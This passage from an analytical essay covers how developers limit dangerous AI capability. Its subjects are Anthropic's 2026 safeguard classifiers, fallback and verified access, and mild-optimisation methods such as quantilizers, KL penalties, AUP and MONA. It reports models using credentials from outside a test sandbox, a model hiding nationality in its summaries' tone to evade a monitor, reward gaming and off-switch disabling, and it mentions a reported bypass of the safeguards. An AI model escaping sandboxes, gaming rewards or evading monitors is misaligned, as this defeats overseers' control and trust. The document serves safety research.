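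Even if narrow systems are possible, companies may not want to sell them. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case that they would. He argued that a large collection of services could provide everything people want from a general intelligence. Each service would do a defined task with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. Nobody would need to build a single agent with its own long-term goals.

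Drexler allowed services to know about subjects outside their tasks. A good translator, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it delivers the translation. This makes his proposal more practical, because it doesn't depend on separating skills inside a network. But many of his services would not be milder variants in the sense used here, because a service with a bounded task, such as the translator, may still know a great deal about weapons.

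A collection of services also lets users, rather than the model, recombine the separate skills. Someone could ask one service to find a flaw, another to write low-level code and a third to test the result. Each step would look innocent, so the operator would have to watch the whole sequence to notice the attack. Michaud and colleagues, who cite Drexler, emphasise instead that a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

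The best-known objection predates Drexler's report and comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Branwen argued that competition would turn tools into agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, and people are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act directly will outperform one that doesn't. Branwen also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, which calculations to run and when to stop will learn more efficiently, so it may beat a tool even at the tool's own task.

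Customer quotes in Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 5 give some support to the economic half of this objection. One customer put the model in charge of several software environments over a weekend, and it asked him only about judgement calls. Another praised it for letting monitoring agents manage parts of their own memory. Anthropic chose these comments to promote a product, so they are weak evidence of how well the model works, but they show what the company thinks buyers want.

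The same release shows that companies do not need every ability equally to compete. Anthropic advertised that Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5 at cybersecurity, and when a safeguard classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Most customers never need a browser exploit, so they lose little. The pressure Branwen describes is towards autonomy and general competence, and a company can respond to it without training a model to attack anything.

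When a hazard depends on rare knowledge, a developer may be able to leave that knowledge out of a model without losing many customers, since few would pay for it. Leaving out hazardous software skills is much harder, because customers do pay for models that can debug unfamiliar code for hours without help, and developing an exploit requires the same skills.

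## Blocking access to a capability that stays in the model

If a company can't remove a dangerous software skill without damaging one that its customers pay for, it can leave the model as it is and control who may use the skill. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic describes the two as configurations of the same model, so Fable 5's safeguards block access to the capability without removing or suppressing it.

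### Refusals, classifiers, fallback and verification

In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until refusing becomes its most probable response. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without its deployment safeguards on single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave a harmless answer to 97.09% of them and refused only 0.03% of sensitive but legitimate requests. Fable 5, with its classifiers running, scored 96.94% on the harmful requests, a difference within the margin of error. The scores are probably this close because the new classifiers don't cover most of the 16 areas.

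Refusal training therefore barely hinders legitimate users. But about 3% of harmful requests still succeeded, even though nobody in this test was trying hard to get past the refusals.

A safeguard classifier runs alongside the model and stops a conversation when it detects a risky subject. With fallback, a weaker model then answers instead. Verified access loosens the classifiers for people who pass a check. In an earlier scheme of this kind, Anthropic vetted users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected its information.

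The table compares the four methods on the three demands that a milder variant has to meet.

| Method | Hazard below a stated level | Other abilities kept | Limit holds under variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only for requests the model recognises as harmful | Almost entirely | Poorly: rewording or fine-tuning can undo it |
| Classifier that blocks | Only when the classifier fires | Yes, except near the forbidden subject | Better against rewording, but not if someone has the weights |
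| Fallback | Yes, at the weaker model's level, when the classifier fires | Better than with blocking, since the user still gets an answer | As for the classifier |
| Verified access | No limit, or a looser one, for approved users | Yes, for approved users | Depends on the checks and on account security |

### The path of a flagged request

When a Fable 5 user asks for help turning a browser bug into an exploit, the request first goes through a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Both results together determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges about hacking, versions of them altered to resemble attempts at evasion, and attacks generated by automated testers, and gave extra weight to long-running tasks because widespread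 abuse would depend on them.

In Anthropic's own apps, the flagged request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have turned on fallback.

For that one request, the user gets something close to a milder variant, because Opus 4.8, which answers it, is weaker at hacking, as the Firefox results showed. If the user then asks about a spreadsheet, Fable 5 answers again. Opus 4.8 is also weaker at ordinary programming, so someone whose harmless debugging question triggers the classifier gets worse programming help.

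With fallback, the developer can say that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, but this holds only if the classifier fires. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, it fired in 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns, so Fable 5 itself was working on the exploit until then. The system card gives no scores for how far it got, though Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in a set of cyber tests. Those tests involved no attempt to evade the safeguards.

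The level of capability that stays accessible also has to be low enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* notes that Opus 4.8 has impressive cyber abilities of its own. Without safeguards, it can reproduce nearly 80% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, and its safeguards cut that to 1%. But when Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get its models to do short offensive tasks, the attacker succeeded on 57% of them with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards, 73% with Opus 4.7 and 5% with Fable 5. Many of these tasks were simple, so the 57% and the 1% aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that a success rate measured on people who ask openly is a poor guide to how often others will succeed.

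Anthropic briefly planned a different kind of limit for requests about building frontier language models, which it feared would speed up less careful competitors. According to the original description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still have answered, but Anthropic would have made it less effective by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector to its activations or attaching a small set of extra weights, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The plan was closer to a milder variant than fallback is, because it would have weakened the running model itself. But a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the model had reached its limit or the company had intervened. Willison reported a day later that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. It now triggers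 an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

### The cost to legitimate users

Most people who ask about security or biology mean no harm, so even an accurate classifier can end up blocking mostly harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmful requests are rare.

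Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they also block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its launch post, the company said that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But almost every biology question triggered a fallback at launch, including questions about lab results or school biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional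 biology research.

In June, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so in its view the bypass had not exposed any capability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

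When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July, it expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The classifiers let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but block exploit generation, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and scans of compiled programs. Anthropic could use narrower safeguards partly because Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at exploitation. A weaker capability can therefore benefit legitimate users too, because the developer needs to block less.

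But later releases suggest that much of the 85% came from the choice of rules and the quality of the classifiers. Fable 5.1, released in September, was stronger than Fable 5, yet in *Made with Fable 5.1* Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because it now allowed this model, too, to look for vulnerabilities. In November, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two measurements are comparable, Fable's interventions had fallen to about 16% of their earlier rate, close to what Anthropic had expected for Opus 5. Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust.

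The safeguards still appeared to reduce performance in general programming. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the interventions probably lowered Fable's results. Part of the five-point gap may be noise, and some of the affected tasks may actually have involved security.

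### Access for verified users

Anthropic introduced safeguards that block cyber requests with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, partly to try them out before releasing stronger models more widely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company also opened a Cyber Verification Program at the same time for security professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards would interrupt.

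In October, Anthropic merged this programme with Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the public models still blocked most cyber work, while the new programme offered three tiers with less blocking. The Korean forum summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) describes the tiers and their conditions. Defense Access covers monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access allows penetration testing and is only for organisations. The highest tier is Specialized Access. Each higher tier has less blocking but requires stricter identity checks and security controls. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data.

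OpenAI also limits access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the strongest cyber abilities for selected users. When an ordinary user's request triggers the safeguards, Astra refuses it, while Anthropic's apps answer it with an older model.

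By late November, Anthropic had extended its scheme considerably but kept its basic form. Flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.2 still went to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests still went to Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the verification programme could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. This is another way to block access to a capability, because the product determines what customers can ask the model to do. Verified security teams in the US public sector also got access to Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service.

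### Why a company would choose blocking

Finding and exploiting flaws depend on the same skills, so a developer may be unable to separate the two inside the weights. But it can often distinguish a request to check a program for mistakes from a request to attack it, and block only the attack. Fable 5.1's rules do this, which reproduces the Firefox pattern through policy even though the underlying model is good at both finding and exploiting flaws.

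The developer can also change the restrictions later. Anthropic added a classifier within three weeks of the Amazon report and relaxed the biology rules two months after launch, without retraining the main model. If it had instead filtered virology out of the pretraining data, reversing that decision would have required teaching the model the subject. Modules like GRAM's, which are switched on for chosen users, would offer some of the same flexibility, but the developer has to choose the subjects they cover before training.

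The main advantage of blocking access is that defenders keep the full capability. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one analyst using Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The participants counted their own findings, and Anthropic has not published how severe the vulnerabilities were or how many have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It expects checking and repairing flaws to become the bottleneck, so a better tool for finding them might add little protection for now.

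Some defenders hesitate to use the full model even when they have access. The Indian Express reports in *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* that India's computer emergency response team has restricted its trials of Mythos to small datasets, because it doesn't want to expose sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. Anthropic can't easily solve this by letting the agency host the model, because Anthropic's classifiers and access rules work only while it controls the servers.

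### What blocking leaves open

Because blocking depends on servers, it gives no protection against someone who steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by theft. It doesn't believe such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

Blocking also doesn't limit the developer or the users it trusts. Anthropic measures dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, and for some tests it uses "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse. The Indian Express, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If that report is right, verified access isn't limited to defensive work, and the scheme's effect depends on whom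 Anthropic and the US government choose to trust.

The model's own actions are a separate danger, because classifiers built to catch misuse by customers are not designed to catch a model that oversteps during an innocent task. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

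Even when the danger comes from a user, a classifier may have too little information to recognise it. In biology, the same experiment can serve helpful or harmful purposes. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A narrower classifier can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if they differ only in what the user plans to do.

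As with Drexler's collection of services, a user may split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Mythos 5 can sometimes notice this within a conversation. In one test, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign as separate technical questions, and the model declined the later ones because of what its earlier answers had provided. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

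Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model with no data retention. Automated checks can still stop individual requests under such an arrangement, but review by the customer offers no protection if the customer is the attacker. If someone divides the work among several companies' models, no single company has the whole record.

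## Limiting how hard a system pursues its goal

Access controls hardly address the danger from a system's own actions. To reduce that danger, researchers have tried to limit how hard a system pursues its goal, so that it settles for an ordinary plan even when it could find an extreme one with a higher score. The system keeps its abilities, so in Bostrom's scheme this approach is closer to domesticity than to stunting. It does little about a user whose goal is harmful, because even a mild attempt to write an exploit may succeed.

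### How a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous

A maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the score is only a proxy for what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got its highest score by circling one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

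A system might choose among 10,000 plans using a score that is accurate for 9,999 of them, which are worth between 0 and 10. The remaining plan exploits an oversight, so it scores 100 but is really worth −1,000. A system that chose at random would pick this plan one time in 10,000, but a maximiser picks it every time, however accurate the score is for the other plans. A more capable system can also think of more plans, so it is more likely to find one like this.

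Testing a weak system may not reveal how a proxy goal will fail in a stronger one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, distinguishes four ways that selecting for a proxy can break the proxy's connection to the real aim. They appear roughly in order as optimisation gets stronger. In the last, called adversarial, another process (possibly one inside the system) manipulates the proxy. This failure is the hardest of the four to observe when optimisation is weak.

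### Satisficers, tasks and mild optimisation

An obvious remedy is to ask for a good enough plan instead of the best one. A system that accepts any plan above some threshold is called a satisficer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained many of his ideas about such systems on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Its article *Mild optimization* uses the example of a system that has to paint one car pink.

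Limiting a system's utility doesn't limit the effort it puts into its goal. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the system can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 99.99% chance of success has higher expected utility than one with a 99.9% chance. The system might therefore keep painting cars, or guard the first one, for as long as this raises the probability even slightly.

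A better satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It may paint one car pink and stop. But it may also choose a plan that uses enormous resources to raise that chance to 99.999999%, since that plan passes the threshold too. The system might also replace itself with a maximiser, or build one to do the job, because that would produce a pink car as well. Which acceptable plan it chooses depends on how it searches.

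Yudkowsky's proposals address both the goal and the search for plans. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. One subtype only answers questions, and another avoids modelling human minds in any detail, even if it understands the material world very well. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a goal is properly limited only if the system can't keep finding better ways to satisfy it by putting in more effort. The pink-car goal fails this test when the system maximises the probability of success.

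Mild optimisation is the further requirement that a system doesn't search very hard for the best way to do even a limited task. A system can aim for low impact without being mild. It could paint a car while trying as hard as possible to minimise its other effects on the world, and this effort might lead it to do something strange. If the measure of impact had a small flaw, a strong search would tend to find it. Arbital therefore recommends combining a limited goal, a penalty on impact and a mild search, so that a flaw in one is less likely to be fatal. It treats mild optimisation as an unsolved problem, mainly because a mild system has to stay mild when it can change itself or build other systems.

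### Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise version of limited optimisation called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer uses a fraction q and a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. These probabilities might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability.

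With q = 0.01, for example, a developer could draw 10,000 plans from the base, score them, keep the best 100 and carry out one at random. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the base might take.

The guarantee follows from how much the quantilizer can raise the probability of any one action. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives the discarded actions a probability of 0, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action:

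quantilizer's probability of a ≤ p(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, with c(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × base's expected harm

If an action would cause a disaster and the base takes it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 100 times as often, or one time in 10,000. The proof doesn't require knowing which action is disastrous or why, and it covers the worst case, in which all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones.

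The quantilizer also achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with this kind of guarantee. If an unknown harm could lie in any action, expected harm is sure to stay within 1/q times the base distribution's level only if no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To maximize expected utility under that cap, a system gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which produces exactly the quantilizer's distribution.

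### When the bound stops being useful

The bound of one in 10,000 applies to a single choice. If a system makes 10,000 such choices, the bound allows one disaster on average. The problem is worse if a disaster requires several choices in sequence, each harmless alone, and the system quantilizes each choice separately. Each step can then multiply the probability by up to 1/q, so n steps can multiply it by up to (1/q)ⁿ. The table uses q = 0.01 and a harmful sequence that the base would produce one time in a million.

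| Choices needed for the harm | Largest increase in probability | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 times | 1, so no protection |

A larger q only delays this. At q = 0.5, the system chooses from the better half of the options each time, but after 20 choices the possible increase is a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A language model's typical answer is far longer than 20 tokens, so quantilizing token by token would guarantee almost nothing.

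The developer could instead treat a whole plan as a single action, sample complete plans from the base and choose from the top 1%. The factor then stays at 100 no matter how many steps the plan has. But for a plan with three independent steps, this selects only about as strongly as choosing from the top 22% at every step, because 0.22³ is about 0.01. The system also has to score the plan before acting and then follow it, even if something unexpected happens. It could write contingencies into the plan, but then it needs a base distribution over much more complicated plans.

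The guarantee can also fail to prevent large losses when ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. Suppose half of the base's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured loss of 100. These cancel out, so the base looks safe on average. But if the losing actions have slightly higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from those and lose 100 every time. Its expected harm is still no more than twice the base's, as the theorem requires, but it no longer gets the benefits that offset the harm.

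Carey finds that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance when the proxy can overestimate an action's true value without limit but can underestimate it by at most a fixed amount. When overestimates are limited but underestimates are not, either pure imitation or pure maximising gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car has to cross a hill, but its proxy score measures how far right it is. In another, a hopping robot should travel forwards but earns its score by leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, the program can score well by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Programs trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the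 quantilizers outperformed them.

The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. A lack of data may be one reason. The top 1% of 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38, while the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four. The theorem assumes that the system has the base distribution, but in practice it learns an imperfect copy from samples.

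### Penalising the average difference from a base

Developers of language models already limit optimisation in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high rewards. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

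training objective = expected reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ base probability) over the new model's actions. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Both this penalty and a quantilizer keep a system near a trusted base, but a quantilizer caps the probability ratio for every action, while the penalty applies only to the average log ratio.

A model can have a small average divergence from its base and still make a rare harm much more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log(100), or about 4.6, from its base, and makes no action more than 100 times as likely. Another model might behave like the base 99% of the time, but in the other 1% take a harmful action that the base takes one time in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but it makes that action 10,000 times as likely.

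Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Their result depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

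For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the base. Rewards above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million adds about as much, at a divergence of only about 0.00003. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from more extreme rewards. If errors in the reward model produce those rewards, the model gets an excellent score by occasionally exploiting the errors, while its answers are no more useful on average than before.

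Quantilizing doesn't restore the lost usefulness. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that samples from the base but accepts only actions with a reward above some threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true value, the average true value of the accepted actions falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises. The bound on harm still holds but weakens as q, the fraction of actions accepted, shrinks. Making q very small would then add risk and hardly any benefit, so an intermediate value would be best.

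These proofs show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 and its reward would rise by less than 0.03, so this would be a poor way to exploit the reward model. The penalty can work well if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But the researchers doubt that errors are independent in practice, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

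### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

One approach measures how much an action changes what the system could do next, and it needs no base distribution. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and flooding a factory interferes with most things anyone might want to do there. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

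The designer gives the system its main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, the system estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total future reward it could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, nothing), the value if it does nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

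penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

AUP reward = main reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the system is. In the following invented example, a robot can reach its goal quickly by knocking over a vase or slowly by going around it.

| | Do nothing | Go around | Knock over |
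|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable value, goal 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Attainable value, goal 2 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Attainable value, goal 3 | 10 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Penalty ÷ 30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

If the fast route gives a main reward of 1 and the slow one 0.95, an ordinary system takes the fast route and knocks over the vase. With λ = 0.67, the fast route is worth about 0.84 and the slow one about 0.94, so the robot goes around the vase, even though nobody specified that vases matter.

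The penalty counts increases in the system's ability to pursue auxiliary goals as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues give the example of a system that expects its operators to switch it off. If it disables the switch, it can pursue most auxiliary goals better than it could when off. Penalizing increases discourages this, whereas a penalty on decreases alone would allow it. It also discourages the system from acquiring money or computing power its task doesn't need.

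The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where possible side effects included wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. Even five random auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effect in the crate world, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. However, the version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. It compared each action with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. The measured change was therefore only 1, but it would have been 250 if the comparison had been with actually being off. The researchers solved this by simulating several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

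A designer also has to find a suitable λ. If it is too low, side effects return, and at any value above 1 the system in these worlds never finishes its task, because finishing ends its ability to pursue everything else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the system becomes useful. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward was enough to limit side effects in those worlds, with only modest overhead.

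*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and replaces the Q-values with scores of any kind. It uses conformal methods, which set a threshold from the errors observed so far, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is more useful than guessing λ in advance when the damage is frequent and minor. But a limit on a long-run rate gives little assurance against a disaster that happens once, and the system can't adjust to harm that nobody notices.

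### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Many of the worrying plans take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor first and exploiting the false reading later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward strengthens the earlier action, so the system can learn such plans even if no human understands them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break this link. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action is trained only on its own immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

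ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The system can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The researchers tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward by passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

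In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion, then decided accordingly. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

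The third task was a grid world in which a camera ended the episode once it saw a box fall into a hole. A program with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both into the hole. The program trained with MONA pushed in a single box as intended. Adding noise to the overseer's approval made good behaviour less reliable, but at every noise level, the program still did the task without cheating at some horizon.

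The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the model being trained learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. This makes it hard to combine MONA with the common practice of improving feedback by looking at results. MONA also can't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write a program that simply contained the expected answers.

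### An AI that only explains and predicts

A more radical option is to build a system without goals in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so if several theories fitted the data, the answer would reflect all of them. The system would help researchers and could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm.

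A Scientist AI is close to the question-answering subtype of Yudkowsky's task-directed system. It avoids the pink-car problem, because changing the world doesn't make an accurate probability any better. But a simple program could query it to find which of a thousand actions would most probably achieve some goal, carry out that action and repeat. Together they would be a maximiser, even though the Scientist AI has no goal of its own. Whoever runs a Scientist AI would therefore have to control the programs that use it as well as the model. There would also be commercial pressure to build such programs, for the reasons Branwen gave about tools and agents.

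### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues against trying to make a powerful system safe by penalising bad plans one at a time. In its example, a system designed to make people happy discovers that heroin would do this. When its programmers penalise giving people heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise all known drugs, it starts researching a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs, it plans to pay humans to do so. Each penalty rules out the plan the programmers had in mind, but the next best plan is usually a similar one that falls just outside the penalty's definition.

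The objection assumes that the system searches for whatever best serves its goal, that there are too many options to list, and that nobody can specify exactly what is good. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can be sure that no other square is equivalent to it, but can't be sure of this when forbidding a chemical.

The loan experiment shows that a model can evade a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the evasion. The monitor blocked any mention of nationality, and the model conveyed it through tone instead. But the model still hid the information in its tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentioning nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

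A commenter called Paul (probably Paul Christiano, who had proposed systems that act on a human's approval) largely agrees with the article's reasoning. But he thinks a system that maximises an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties is so clearly unworkable that sensible developers won't build it. According to a reply to his comment, approval-based systems will also turn out to search for a maximum somewhere once someone works out the details. MONA gives some support to Paul's side because it prevented multi-step cheating without a list of forbidden strategies, but a MONA system still has a reason to win approval by misleading the overseer.

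Arbital recommends limiting a system to approved strategies instead of allowing every strategy that isn't on a forbidden list. A quantilizer comes close to this because it never takes an action that its base distribution would not take. AUP uses a general measure instead of a forbidden list, but it is more vulnerable than a quantilizer because a strong enough system might still find a harmful plan that barely changes the measured values.

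### Where a safe base could come from

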